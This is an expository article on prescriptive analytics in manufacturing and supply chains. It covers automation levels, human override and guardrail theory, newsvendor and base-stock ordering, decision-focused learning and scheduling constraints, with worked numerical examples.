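# Prescriptive analytics and human judgement in factories and supply chains

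## What prescriptive analytics is and who can hold the decision

Prescriptive analytics is software that computes a recommended or automatic action from data, forecasts, goals and constraints. In a factory or supply chain, the action may be an order for 400 cartons, a new sequence of jobs on a machine, or a different temperature for a furnace. *Data-Driven Prescriptive Analytics Applications* (Moesmann and Pedersen, 2024), a survey of 104 papers, describes an emerging field of business analytics that suggests concrete options for solving business problems. The label is newer than the practice, since companies have for decades computed order quantities and production schedules with operations research, the mathematics of optimising decisions such as stock levels, schedules and routes. Much of the best field evidence on how people work with such software comes from retail distribution and warehousing,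 and less comes from production lines.

Researchers use the term "prescriptive analytics" loosely. Stefani and Zschech reviewed the literature in 2018 and found no consistent understanding of what a prescriptive system consists of. In *Technical Readiness of Prescriptive Analytics Platforms*, Niederhaus, Migenda and colleagues complain that many publications use the term as a buzzword and implement no prescription.

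In manufacturing, the term "prescriptive analytics" usually comes up in connection with Industry 4.0, a programme that began in Germany to connect machines, sensors and planning software so that companies can use data to run production. In *A Human-in-the-loop manufacturing control architecture for the next generation of production systems*, Cimini, Pirola and colleagues list fourteen technologies that the literature treats as the foundations of Industry 4.0, including networked sensors, cloud computing, simulation and advanced robots. They classify ten of these as assisting mental work, such as collecting data, planning and deciding, and four as assisting physical work. The programme therefore affects the jobs of planners and supervisors at least as much as those of assemblers.

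### From a vibration reading to an instruction

Writers on data analytics usually divide it into four steps. Descriptive analytics covers what happened, diagnostic analytics why it happened, predictive analytics what will happen, and prescriptive analytics what to do about it. Some writers leave out the diagnostic step.

An invented example shows the difference. A sensor on a conveyor motor measures vibration, and over ten days the reading climbs from 3 to 7 millimetres per second. A chart of that rise is descriptive analytics. The vibration peaks at the frequency typical of a damaged bearing, which gives the diagnosis. A model trained on earlier failures puts the chance of a breakdown within three weeks at 60 per cent, which is a forecast. The prescription is the action the maintenance manager should take, in this case replacing the bearing on Thursday night. To recommend that, the software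 needs facts that the vibration sensor can't supply: the line has no orders to run that night, a spare bearing is in the storeroom, a fitter is on shift, and a daytime breakdown would cost far more than a few hours of overtime.

*Reference Architecture for the Integration of Prescriptive Analytics Use Cases* (2024), a German paper on smart factories, and the survey by Niederhaus and colleagues both describe human influence as falling and automation as rising with each step up the analytics ladder. This conflates how far the calculation goes with who has the authority to act on it. A relay that cuts the motor's power when vibration reaches 11 millimetres per second does so without a forecast or anyone's approval, whereas an elaborate optimiser may only display a recommendation that the maintenance manager ignores.

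### The decisions concerned

Most of the relevant uses involve six kinds of decision. The frequencies in the table are typical and vary widely between industries.

| Decision | What the software prescribes | How often | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replenishment | How much of each item to order for a store, warehouse or line | Daily to weekly for each item | Lost sales or a stopped line if too low; waste, markdowns and tied-up capital if too high |
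| Production scheduling | Which job runs next on which machine | Each shift or day, and after every disruption | Late orders, idle machines, extra changeovers |
| Maintenance timing | When to service or replace a part | Every few weeks or months for each machine | Wasted part life if too early; breakdown and possible injury if too late |
| Quality release | Whether a part or batch may leave the plant | Every part or batch | Scrap and delay if too strict; recalls and harm to customers if too lax |
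| Process setpoints | The temperature, pressure or feed rate to hold | Every few seconds to every few hours | Energy, off-specification product, in bad cases damaged equipment |
| Staffing | How many people work where and when | Weekly, with same-day changes | Overtime, missed shipments, tired or idle workers |

How often a decision must be made limits how closely a person can review it. A planner who had to approve 5,000 order lines in an eight-hour shift would have less than six seconds for each, and nobody can approve a valve position that changes every second. Replacing a bearing leaves time to phone the fitter and walk to the machine. It also matters how large an error could be and how easily it could be reversed. The next delivery can often make up for a slightly low order of tinned tomatoes, but a batch of contaminated medicine is much harder to get back once it has left the plant.

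### Support, automation and the scales

In decision support, the software recommends and a person decides, so the Thursday instruction reaches the maintenance manager as a proposal. In decision automation, the software's decision takes effect without a person approving it, so the system itself books the fitter and blocks out the machine in the schedule. A person is "in the loop" if they must approve or make each decision before it takes effect, and "on the loop" if the software acts by itself while they watch and can intervene.

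Engineers have long wanted something finer than these pairs. The best-known scale comes from underwater work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control submersible vehicles and their manipulator arms from a distance, and set out ten levels of automation. In the wording that later became standard they run roughly as follows:

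1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
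9. It acts, and its own program determines whether the person hears of it.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. They argued that designers should choose these degrees carefully because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of their work.

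Three decisions from the table show why it is useful to rate each stage separately. In replenishment for a supermarket chain, tills and stock records supply the data and a forecasting model analyses them, both with little human help. If the system sends every order at two o'clock unless a planner has changed it, the deciding stage is at level 6. The order goes out electronically. For the bearing, gathering and analysis may be just as automatic, but the work order goes live only when the manager approves it (level 5), and the fitter does the work by hand. A furnace under closed-loop control, in which software measures a process and adjusts it continuously without approval of each step, is at level 7 or 8 for deciding, and its valves move automatically. A single number for each system would not show that all three are nearly alike in the first two stages.

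Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, criticised the scales in a 2020 text available from the STS Roundtable, arguing that a one-dimensional scale can represent only situations in which more automation means less human control. In his view, the division into four stages refines the levels but still implies that full automation is the goal. He also quotes Sheridan's remark from 2000 that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected". Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the approach, which he helped to design. In its trade-off model, a higher degree of automation tends to improve routine performance but make recovery harder when the automation fails. Wickens holds that simpler and more elaborate versions of this model can meet some of the doubts about its use in design. The scales describe automation in factories and warehouses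 well enough, but they don't show which level a company should choose.

### Four powers a person may hold

A level on a scale describes what the software does, but only partly what a person may do. A person may have at least four distinct powers. The power to approve lets them hold an action back until they consent. The power to alter lets them change an order, for example from 400 cartons to 250. The power to stop lets them halt an action under way or switch the equipment to manual control. The power to set goals and limits lets them decide what the software aims at, such as a 98 per cent chance of having an item in stock, and within which guardrails. A guardrail is a fixed limit on what the software or the person may do, such as a cap on order size.

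Companies can grant these powers separately. A planner may have to accept or reject an order without being able to change the quantity. A control-room operator may be allowed to switch off the furnace optimiser but have no say over its target. A supply-chain director who sets the stock target influences every order without looking at the orders themselves.

Researchers have recently begun to classify systems this way. Wissuchek and Zschech (2024), in *Prescriptive analytics systems revised*, reviewed 262 articles for what users delegate to the software and identified four types of system: advisory, executive, adaptive and self-governing. Their earlier *Survey and Systematization of Prescriptive Analytics Systems* (2023) found that research concentrated on technical questions and under-represented the human perspective.

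In practice, people use "human in the loop" for all of these arrangements, which makes claims about it hard to compare. *Human-in-Loop* (2023), a review of smart manufacturing from the University of Limerick, applies the phrase to people who operate a system, people who monitor one, and possibly even users who receive its services. Yet it also says that an operator who only signs off, or only sets limits for a machine-learning algorithm, is not fully in the loop. *Reference Architecture for the Integration of Prescriptive Analytics Use Cases* describes a factory system that presents its decision to the user "for confirmation or veto" and then executes it autonomously. If the user is busy elsewhere and doesn't respond, a system that needs confirmation does nothing, while one that allows a veto goes ahead. By the definitions given above, the user who must confirm is in the loop and the user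 who can only veto is on it.

An override occurs when a person changes or rejects an action the software prescribed. Adherence is the share of prescriptions that people carry out unchanged. If a system proposes 100 orders and the planner changes 15 and rejects 5, adherence is 80 per cent.

Neither figure shows whether the planner did well. She may have cut an order because she knew that roadworks would close the store next week. That is private information, which is relevant knowledge that the person has and the software's data do not contain. Or she may have cut it because last month's proposal was wrong, even though the software's orders beat hers on average. That would be algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it does better than the person. The opposite error is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without adequate checking,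 including when it is wrong. A planner who clicks through a long list and approves an order for 4,000 cartons instead of 400 is a likely example. A log of clicks records a sound override and an averse one in the same way, so an analyst has to compare results over many decisions to tell them apart.

### Removing the person and removing the error

Some researchers expect prescriptive systems to eliminate human error by taking the decision away from people. Niederhaus and colleagues say this most plainly. They write that the purpose of prescriptive analytics is to ensure that no human error at the moment of decision cancels out the preceding analysis, and their aims extend to full automation that eliminates the need for human intervention. Weller and Dumitrescu (2025), in *Decision-Driven Analytics in Smart Factories*, write more modestly of a promise to reduce human errors and make companies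 less dependent on individual decision-makers. These statements are background to a survey and an engineering proposal, and they come with references to other publications but no error rates for people or software.

There is good reason to doubt the strong version. The psychologist James Reason argued in 1990 that automation merely moves human error from the operator to the designer, the maintenance staff and the supervisor, according to a 2013 presentation at GSAW, a workshop on spacecraft ground systems. Somebody still has to choose the stock target and enter the supplier's delivery time. If that person enters 3 days instead of 13, every order to the supplier will be placed too late, and there may be no planner left to notice. Niederhaus and colleagues themselves concede that the quality of a prescription depends heavily on the data and the prediction algorithm.

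*Reference Architecture for the Integration of Prescriptive Analytics Use Cases* observes that a few experts hold the knowledge about production, and that companies lose it when those experts retire, fall ill or lose their jobs. Companies that want to depend less on individuals therefore have a reason to put this knowledge into software. Until they have done so, they also have a reason to let the experts override the software.

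The opposing claim is that factories will need human supervision for the foreseeable future. *Human in the Loop* (Turner, Ma and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the literature on automated manufacturing, including "lights-out" factories that run without people inside, and concluded that even the most autonomous production will at first need people to supervise it. It cites a study of an automated satellite control system at NASA, which needed a significant number of human interventions to work correctly and whose operators could not inspect its lower-level tasks. *Human-in-Loop* reaches much the same conclusion, on the grounds that many manufacturing tasks will resist complete automation and that AI could not yet diagnose and repair its own faults. These judgements, based on the technology of 2021 and 2023, can go out of date.

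So far, systems labelled prescriptive have stayed closer to the supervised model. *Reference Architecture for the Integration of Prescriptive Analytics Use Cases* summarises a survey by Niederhaus and colleagues of platforms described in publications from 2015 to 2023. The survey found no platform that went beyond augmenting human decisions, and most offered only decision support. In October 2025, Weller and Dumitrescu wrote that prescriptive analytics still played only a minor role in real manufacturing. This may be due more to the difficulty of integrating such software into existing plants than to the value of human judgement.

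Needing a supervisor does not guarantee a good one. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) noted that automation had created more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". According to the GSAW presentation, operators in such jobs are likely to lose skill and lose touch with the process, and may recover less well from a failure. A company could keep a person on the loop, satisfy everyone who asked for human supervision, and still get little protection from it. To find out how much the person helps, someone has to run the same decisions with and without them and compare the costs.

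## How software computes a prescription and where errors enter

A calculation with six parts produces a prescription. The data record past events and the present state, such as sales and stock. A forecast uses them to estimate something unknown, such as next week's demand. The objective assigns a cost to each possible outcome, and the constraints rule out actions that the company can't carry out. A program called a solver then searches the permitted actions for the quantity or sequence with the lowest expected cost. The last part is the action itself, such as an order to a supplier or a job list for a machine. Software that controls a furnace repeats much the same steps every few seconds.

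*Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) describes each step from data to recommendation in a public distribution system. Every quarter, Sierra Leone's National Medical Supplies Agency divides a limited stock of free medicines for pregnant women and small children among health facilities. Its software collects monthly consumption figures from a national health database, and stock levels and expiry dates from the warehouse system. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, estimates a range of possible demand for each product at each facility. The solver takes many demand scenarios from this forecast and finds the allocation with the smallest average shortage across them, constrained mainly by the central stock. It uses linear programming, a standard method for problems in which the objective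 and limits are proportional to quantities. District pharmacists receive the result as a recommendation, which they and the central planners can override.

The agency first used the system in 2023, in five randomly selected districts out of 16. Chung and colleagues compared 312 facilities there with a weighted combination of 746 facilities elsewhere and estimated that consumption of the allocated products rose by 19 per cent. Planners made few changes to the recommendations, and the overlap between recommended and actual allocations ranged from 0.89 to 1. The old procedure was easy to improve on, however. It relied on an Excel tool that missed seasonal demand and that pharmacists often corrected by hand, and officials estimated that about 42 per cent of facility requests went unfulfilled. Because the study compared one whole procedure with another, its estimate can't separate the effect of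 the forecast from that of the optimisation.

### The newsvendor rule

The simplest prescription concerns one product and one period. A newsvendor must decide in the morning how many papers to buy, without knowing how many customers will come, and unsold papers are worthless the next day. The economist Francis Edgeworth solved a version of this problem in 1888 for a bank's cash reserves.

Let q be the order, D the uncertain demand, p the margin on a sale and h the cost of a leftover unit. The expected cost of ordering the wrong amount is

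C(q) = p · E[max(D − q, 0)] + h · E[max(q − D, 0)]

where E stands for the average over all possible levels of demand. Now suppose the vendor considers one more paper. Let F(q) be the probability that demand is no higher than q. The extra paper sells with probability 1 − F(q) and earns p, and it stays unsold with probability F(q) and costs h. It is worth buying as long as p · (1 − F(q)) is larger than h · F(q). The best order q* is the point where the two are equal, which gives

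F(q*) = p / (p + h)

The vendor should therefore order up to the p/(p + h) quantile of demand, a ratio that textbooks call the critical fractile.

If a carton earns 3 euros when sold and costs 1 euro when left over, the critical fractile is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. If demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 25, the 0.75 quantile lies 0.674 standard deviations above the mean, so the order is 100 + 0.674 × 25, or about 117 cartons. The expected cost of ordering too many or too few is then about 32 euros per period, compared with 40 euros for an order of 100.

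With an order of 117 cartons, demand exceeds stock in one period out of four. This is by design, because preventing these shortages would cost more than it saves. If a planner responds to an empty shelf by adding 20 cartons to every order, she will hear fewer complaints, but the expected cost will rise back to 40 euros.

### Orders that take time to arrive

Most stock does not expire overnight, and most suppliers don't deliver at once. A base-stock policy extends the newsvendor rule to this case. It sets a target for all stock in hand and on its way, and each order fills the gap between the target and the present total. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, use such a policy as the operations-research baseline in tests that also cover language models and combinations of the two. Their target is

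B = (1 + L) · μ + z · √(1 + L) · σ

Here L is the delivery delay in periods, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of demand in one period, and z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the critical fractile. Stock in hand and on order has to cover demand for 1 + L periods. Mean demand grows in proportion to the number of periods, but the standard deviation grows only with its square root, because high and low periods partly cancel out.

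With a delay of four periods, the carton example gives 5 × 100 + 0.674 × 2.236 × 25, or about 538. If the warehouse has 60 cartons and another 420 are on the way, the policy orders 58. To limit large swings in ordering, Baek and colleagues also cap each order at the mean demand of one period plus 1.645 standard deviations, here 141 cartons.

The formula is exact only in special cases, such as normally distributed demand and immediate delivery. When deliveries take time and customers buy elsewhere if an item is out of stock, the optimum becomes intractable to compute, so companies use approximations like this one.

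### Predict, then optimise

In both rules the forecast comes first and the optimisation second. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, describe this sequence as the usual practice and write it in a general form. A model f turns what is known today, x, into a forecast of costs, ĉ = f(x). The solver then picks

w*(ĉ) = the w in S that minimises ĉᵀw

where w is the decision, S is the set of decisions the constraints allow, and ĉᵀw is the forecast cost of the decision. In delivery routing, x might include the weather and the time of day, ĉ the predicted travel time on every road, and w the roads the van takes.

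For routing, a good forecast of the average is enough, because total travel time is the sum of the times on the chosen roads. The newsvendor needs more than the average, because software that treats a forecast of 100 cartons as certain will order 100, which can be the wrong quantity even if 100 is the correct average.

Bertsimas and Kallus (2014), in *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics*, proposed a way to keep the uncertainty. Their method uses past cases that resemble today's, and finds the decision that would have cost least across them:

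ẑ(x) = the z that minimises Σ wᵢ(x) · c(z; yᵢ)

Each yᵢ is a past outcome, c(z; yᵢ) is what decision z would have cost in that case, and the weight wᵢ(x) is larger for cases more like today. Suppose the five most similar past Fridays had demand of 70, 90, 100, 115 and 125 cartons. Ordering the average demand, 100 cartons, would have cost an average of 32 euros per Friday. Ordering 115 would have cost 23 euros, the lowest of any quantity.

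Bertsimas and Kallus simulated a problem with five warehouses and twelve delivery locations. Decisions based on a single predicted number stopped improving before they reached the optimum, however much data was added, while decisions based on weighted past cases approached it. With fewer than about 64 past observations, though, methods that ignored side information such as web searches did as well or better. Bertsimas and Kallus also applied the weighting method to a media distributor that shipped about a billion units a year to some 50,000 retail locations. Using company and internet data closed 88 per cent of the gap between a baseline decision and one made with perfect foresight.

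### Training the forecast on the decision

Companies usually train a forecasting model to minimise its errors. Decision-focused learning trains it to minimise the cost of the resulting decisions, which can favour a different model. In an invented example, a factory can machine a batch itself or send it to a contractor for 2,000 euros. The cost of machining in-house rises more and more steeply as batches get harder, but the company forecasts it with a straight line. Line A is the least-squares line, which has the smallest squared error of any straight line. Line B forecasts 200 euros less than Line A for every batch.

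| Difficulty | True in-house cost | Line A | Choice with A | Line B | Choice with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 900 | in-house | 700 | in-house |
| 2 | 1,400 | 1,500 | in-house | 1,300 | in-house |
| 3 | 1,900 | 2,100 | contractor | 1,900 | in-house |
| 4 | 2,600 | 2,700 | contractor | 2,500 | contractor |
| 5 | 3,500 | 3,300 | contractor | 3,100 | contractor |

Line A forecasts more accurately, with a typical error (root mean squared error) of 167 euros against 261 for line B. But using line A means sending every batch of difficulty 3 to the contractor, which wastes 100 euros each time, while using line B leads to the right choice in all five cases.

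Elmachtoub and Grigas measure this waste with what they call the SPO loss, after the initials of their title:

ℓ(ĉ, c) = cᵀw*(ĉ) − z*(c)

The first term is the true cost of the decision based on the forecast, and z*(c) is the lowest cost possible if the true costs c had been known. For line A at difficulty 3 the loss is 2,000 − 1,900 = 100, and everywhere else it is zero. The paper's own example has 20 data points and two routes with nonlinear costs. The least-squares lines follow the points closely but cross in the wrong place, while the lines trained on the SPO loss fit the data very poorly but lead to the correct choice every time.

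Training on this loss directly is difficult. If the forecast for difficulty 3 falls from 2,100 to 2,050, the loss stays at 100, and it drops to zero only once the forecast passes 2,000. A training program that works by small improvements gets no hint about which way to move. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore replace the loss with an upper bound that slopes:

ℓ₊(ĉ, c) = max over w in S of (c − 2ĉ)ᵀw + 2ĉᵀw*(c) − z*(c)

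In the example, this substitute, the SPO+ loss, falls from 300 at a forecast of 2,100 to 200 at 2,050 and zero at 1,950. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) still uses it for the same reason.

Many alternatives now exist, and Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) compared eleven methods on seven problems in *Decision-Focused Learning*. According to Liu's tutorial with the same main title, *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026), the approach tends to do better than ordinary training when the forecasting model has the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. If the form is right, ordinary training can learn faster from the same data, because the decision loss treats all forecasts that lead to the same choice as equally good and so discards information. The theory is much better developed for uncertain costs than for uncertain constraints. A production plan that fits a line's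 average capacity may be impossible on many days, and for some problems no single forecast leads to the best plan.

Published examples of systems in daily use are harder to find than published methods, but the Sierra Leone system is one. Chung and colleagues wrote their own algorithm because they found existing ones too slow at their scale or incompatible with the rest of their software. During training, their algorithm gives more weight to facilities that are likely to run short.

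Decision-focused learning also makes the software harder to judge by eye. A planner who compared the two lines with last year's costs would reject line B, although it leads to better choices. Line B also works well only for the decision it was fitted to. If the contractor's price rises to 2,550 euros, a planner using line B would keep batches of difficulty 4 in-house at a loss of 50 euros, whereas one using line A would correctly send them out.

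### A schedule and a missing tool

Production scheduling follows the same pattern, but the difficulty lies more in the constraints than in the forecast. Nasuta, Cisi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning*, scheduled metal-processing lines that make car parts such as doors and hoods. They used constraint programming, in which the modeller states what must be true of a valid schedule and a solver searches for the best one. Each batch becomes a time interval on one of the lines that can make it, and intervals on the same line may not overlap. The solver minimises

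Z = w₁ · C + w₂ · Σ Tⱼ

where C is the time at which the last batch finishes, Tⱼ is how late batch j is (zero if it is on time), and the weights w₁ and w₂ express how much each matters.

A much smaller invented problem has three jobs and two identical machines. Both weights are 1.

| Job | Hours of work | Due at hour |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 6 |

The solver must choose a machine and a start time for each job. It puts A on machine 1 from hour 0 to 4, and B on machine 2 from hour 0 to 3, followed by C from 3 to 5. Every job is on time and the work ends at hour 5, so Z is 5. No schedule can do better, since two machines can't finish nine hours of work by hour 4.

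Suppose that A and B need the same clamping fixture and the plant owns only one. The schedule has both jobs running from hour 0 to 3, so nobody can carry it out. The model lacked the constraint that either A ends before B starts or B ends before A starts. With that constraint added, the best schedule runs B from 0 to 3 and A from 3 to 7, with C on the other machine. A is two hours late and Z rises to 9.

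A supervisor would discover the problem as soon as the second fitter went looking for the fixture. If she gives it to A and makes machine 2 wait to run B and then C, Z is 15. If she starts C on machine 2 during the wait, Z is 10, close to the best result. She might also see that B should have had the fixture first, since there are only three jobs. With sixty, she would probably still spot the conflict but have little chance of finding the best way to resolve it, so she would do better to have someone add the constraint and recalculate the schedule.

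Developers may leave even a known constraint out of the calculation because it makes the problem too hard to solve. Nasuta and colleagues first tried to assign machines and workers together, but the solver often found no valid plan in a practical time. They split the problem, so the software now fixes the machine schedule before it assigns workers.

### Wrong data and changed demand

Errors can enter this calculation in five ways. The data may be wrong or late, demand may have changed, the constraints may be incomplete, the objective may leave out something managers are judged on, and earlier overrides may have distorted the records the software learns from. People on site can notice some of these errors much more easily than others.

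The base-stock order of 58 cartons would be too small if 100 of the 420 cartons on the way had been lost in transit. The true total would be 380, and the policy should then order as much as its cap allows. It would instead order 58, and would keep ordering too little until the lost cartons were removed from the records. Baek and colleagues tested this kind of failure in simulation, with orders that arrived after one, two or three periods or never. Their score is profit as a share of what a seller would earn by meeting all demand with no leftovers. The base-stock policy scored 0.154 in these cases and 0.445 across all 1,320 test cases. Players in the researchers' classroom game raised their orders after shipments vanished. A warehouse clerk can see that a lorry hasn't come, but on the day a delivery is due, the clerk may be unable to tell whether it is lost or late.

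Late data have a similar effect in maintenance. In *A Review of Data-Driven Decision-Making Methods for Industry 4.0 Maintenance Applications*, Bousdekis, Lepenioti and colleagues (2021) found that a common weakness of published methods was processing data in batches instead of in real time. A fitter may hear a bearing grinding hours before the next batch arrives. Neither the fitter nor the software can detect a crack that does not yet affect sound, heat or vibration.

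Missing data are harder to notice, particularly when they follow a pattern. In Sierra Leone, records were missing more often in poorer areas, where facilities lacked staff, so a model trained on the records would fit the better-staffed facilities best. Chung and colleagues corrected for this by adjusting the forecasts for places with poor data towards an estimate based on local population. A nurse could also report the patients she turned away, whom the consumption figures omit, but she couldn't count those who stayed at home because they had heard the medicine was gone.

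When demand changes, correct data from before the change can produce poor forecasts. In one of Baek and colleagues' simulated patterns, average demand jumps from 100 to 200 after 20 observations. Their base-stock policy gives every past period equal weight, so five periods later its forecast has only reached 120. The policy scored 0.802 when demand was stable and 0.557 when demand fell abruptly. Part of that difference arose because the task was harder, as even the best of the four methods they tested scored only 0.656 after the fall.

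The clearest case of private information is when a store manager knows why demand will change before any sales figure shows it, for example because she has heard that a competitor is closing down. Without such a reason, she can interpret one unusual week no better than the software can. If demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 25, it reaches 140 or more by chance about once in 18 periods, and nobody can tell from that single figure whether it is chance or the start of a real change in demand.

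### What the constraints and the objective leave out

People often find a missing constraint when they try to carry out the plan, as with the fixture. They are less likely to notice one that has never mattered. If A and B have always run on different days, nobody may think of the shared fixture until someone tries to run them together. Some models also include a false assumption about what an action achieves. Bousdekis and colleagues report that many maintenance models assume a perfect repair, after which the part is as good as new. The fitter who put a new bearing on a worn shaft knows that the repair was not perfect, though she can only guess how long it will last.

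An incomplete objective is harder to recognise because the resulting plan works and looks efficient. Nasuta and colleagues showed their schedules to car industry experts in 16 test sessions. The experts rated the system as effective but wanted it to penalise batches that finish far too early and to keep workers on the same assignments for longer. The formula for the machine schedule included only lateness and the finishing time, so it could not account for either request. A batch finished two weeks early scored the same as one finished an hour early, even if it blocked the aisle until its due date.

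The carton example shows how such a gap can lead to an override. The software counts 1 euro for a leftover carton. The store manager's bonus depends on waste, and to her a leftover carton is as bad as a lost sale, so in effect she uses h = 3. Her critical fractile is 0.5, and she cuts the order from 117 to 100. By the software's objective, this costs the company 8 euros per period. But if disposal costs 3 euros per carton, her order is better, costing about 60 euros per period compared with 73 for an order of 117. To determine which order is better, the company has to find out what a leftover carton costs.

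The manager can say what she is judged on, but nobody in the store can observe the full cost of a lost sale, which includes losing customers who find the shelf empty and never return. Other omissions are matters of policy. The Sierra Leone objective adds up the units missing for each product, so a shortage of 100 units at one clinic counts the same as a shortage of 10 at each of ten clinics. A pharmacist may well object to that, and more data would not settle the disagreement.

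### Records shaped by earlier overrides

Software that learns from past results also learns from the human decisions that affected them. Suppose it recommends 117 cartons and the planner, expecting roadworks, cuts the order to 80. The roadworks never start and 110 customers want a carton, but the store can sell only 80. If the software treats sales as demand, it will lower its next forecast, and the planner's mistaken override will look exactly right.

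The same distortion can build up without any override. An order of 117 limits recorded sales to 117, so any demand above that goes unrecorded. Software that fits a normal distribution to these sales would estimate a mean of about 96 and a standard deviation of about 20, and would order 110 next time. If it were then refitted only to sales under that order, it would order 106, although demand hadn't changed.

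A sold-out shelf shows only that demand was at least as high as the stock. Statisticians call such records censored, and Bertsimas and Kallus extend their method to them. They also deal with decisions that influence the outcome, such as prices. A company that has always charged 10 euros has no record of demand at 12 and needs further assumptions to estimate it.

The planner could have noticed that the shelf was empty by noon and that the road was open. To use this information, the company has to save the original recommendation, the changed order, the reason for the change and the time the product sold out. Even then, no one can know exactly how many of the 117 cartons would have sold. The store might estimate the number from the rate of sales before noon, or leave some recommendations unchanged and record what happens.

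## Theory of when a human override improves the decision

People who favour letting planners override software usually argue that planners have private information, such as a store manager's knowledge of coming roadworks. But planners also add errors, which is why others want to restrict overrides. Some of these errors are noise, as when a planner would treat the same news differently on Monday and on Friday, and some are bias, such as a habit of rounding every order up. Most overrides contain both information and error, so whether they help depends on which is larger.

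### The override condition

Suppose demand is

D = f + s + u

where f is the software's forecast, s is a deviation from it that the planner can see coming, and u is a part that nobody can predict. The planner adjusts the forecast by s + b, where b is her own error. Assume that s, b and u are independent and that u averages zero. The forecast alone then misses demand by s + u, and the adjusted forecast misses it by u − b. The mean squared errors are

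without the override: E[s²] + E[u²]

with the override: E[b²] + E[u²]

The unpredictable part appears in both, so the override lowers the mean squared error only if E[s²] is larger than E[b²].

Suppose all three parts have a mean of zero, with standard deviations of 15 for s, 10 for b and 20 for u. The mean squared error is 225 + 400 = 625 without the override and 100 + 400 = 500 with it. If the standard deviations of s and b are swapped, the override raises the error from 500 to 625. In the first case, the standard deviation of the error falls from 25, the figure in the carton example, to 22.4. Under the newsvendor rule, expected cost would fall in proportion, from about 32 to 28 euros per period, as long as the company also reduces its safety margin to match.

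A planner's bias adds its full square to E[b²]. A planner who adds 8 cartons to every order, with noise of standard deviation 6 on top, has E[b²] = 64 + 36 = 100, the same as an unbiased planner with a standard deviation of 10. But once the company has measured the bias, it can subtract 8 cartons from each of the planner's orders, and it can't remove the noise this way.

The result also depends on which forecasts the planner adjusts. Suppose she has a real signal in only one week out of ten, with a standard deviation of 30 in those weeks, and makes an error with a standard deviation of 10 whenever she adjusts. Averaged over all weeks, E[s²] is 90. If she adjusts every week, the mean squared error rises from 490 to 500. If she adjusts only when she has a signal, it falls to 410. To do this, she must recognise when she knows something useful, and people may be poor at that. According to *Discretion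 in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people rely too much on an algorithm when their own insight is worth more, and too little when it is worth less.

A company can also apply only a share k of each adjustment. The mean squared error is then (1 − k)²E[s²] + k²E[b²] + E[u²], which is lowest at

k = E[s²] / (E[s²] + E[b²])

For the better planner above, k is about 0.69, and for the worse one about 0.31. In both cases the error falls to 469, so even a planner whose full overrides do harm has useful information. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, cite a similar finding by Ibrahim and colleagues on forecasts of surgery duration. Ibrahim and colleagues recommended giving the algorithm the human adjustment as an input, because people can improve its forecasts even when their own are less accurate.

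The independence assumption makes two common mistakes easy to miss. A planner may overreact to real news, and if she adjusts by twice the right amount, she ends up as far from demand as the forecast was. She may also add cartons for a holiday that the forecast already includes, in which case s is zero and her whole adjustment is error.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) treats yes-or-no decisions in a similar way. It splits the value of a recommendation system into the result of following every recommendation and the gain or loss when people deviate. The system can also make no recommendation, which can be better when the person already decides well. In an online experiment that simulated hiring, the best results came from an algorithm designed for people who follow advice mainly when they are unsure. People who used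 it did better than either unassisted people or the best algorithm alone. Hiring differs from ordering stock, but a planner with 5,000 order lines to check also has reason to want advice concentrated where she needs it.

Discretion may also affect what other people report. *Adversarial Elicitation* (2026) analyses a decision-maker who relies on information from an agent but can't verify it. In the arrangement with the best guaranteed result, a fixed rule makes most of the decisions, the decision-maker keeps discretion over the rest, and the agent gives only a yes-or-no report. The paper mainly interprets the rule as an algorithm and the discretion as human oversight, each of which helps to draw out information. In a supply chain, the agent might be a sales manager who exaggerates demand to secure stock. The override condition omits this effect because it takes the planner's information as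 given.

### Guardrails and growing data

Instead of changing individual orders, a manager can set a guardrail and let the software decide within it. Chen and colleagues study this arrangement mathematically, with the pricing of petrol as their main example. The software recommends 5.10 dollars a gallon, but the station around the corner charges 4.80, so the manager allows no more than 5.00. If Xa is the software's decision and Xh the manager's cap, the company carries out

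X̂ = min(Xa, Xh)

Neither the software nor the manager knows the best decision, x*. Chen and colleagues assume that the loss l is never negative and never falls as a decision moves further from x* in either direction. The benefit of the cap is then

E[l(Xa)] − E[l(X̂)] = E[(l(Xa) − l(Xh)) · 1(Xh ≤ Xa)]

where the last factor is 1 when the software's decision reaches the cap and 0 otherwise. A cap above x* can't do harm, because it only ever moves the decision closer to x*. If it is very high, however, it never has any effect. A cap below x* may block good decisions. The best fixed cap is exactly x*, with no safety margin, but a manager who knew x* wouldn't need the software.

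Chen and colleagues also show that a cap becomes less useful as data accumulate, because the software's error shrinks while the manager's stays the same. Suppose the software estimates average demand from n past periods, and demand has a standard deviation of 25. The mean squared error of the estimate is then 625/n. The manager sets the cap without using these data, and half the time it is 5 cartons below the true average. Under their conditions, the cap is certain to help with up to 12 periods of data and certain not to help from 50 periods on. In between, whether it helps also depends on how high the cap is when it isn't too low.

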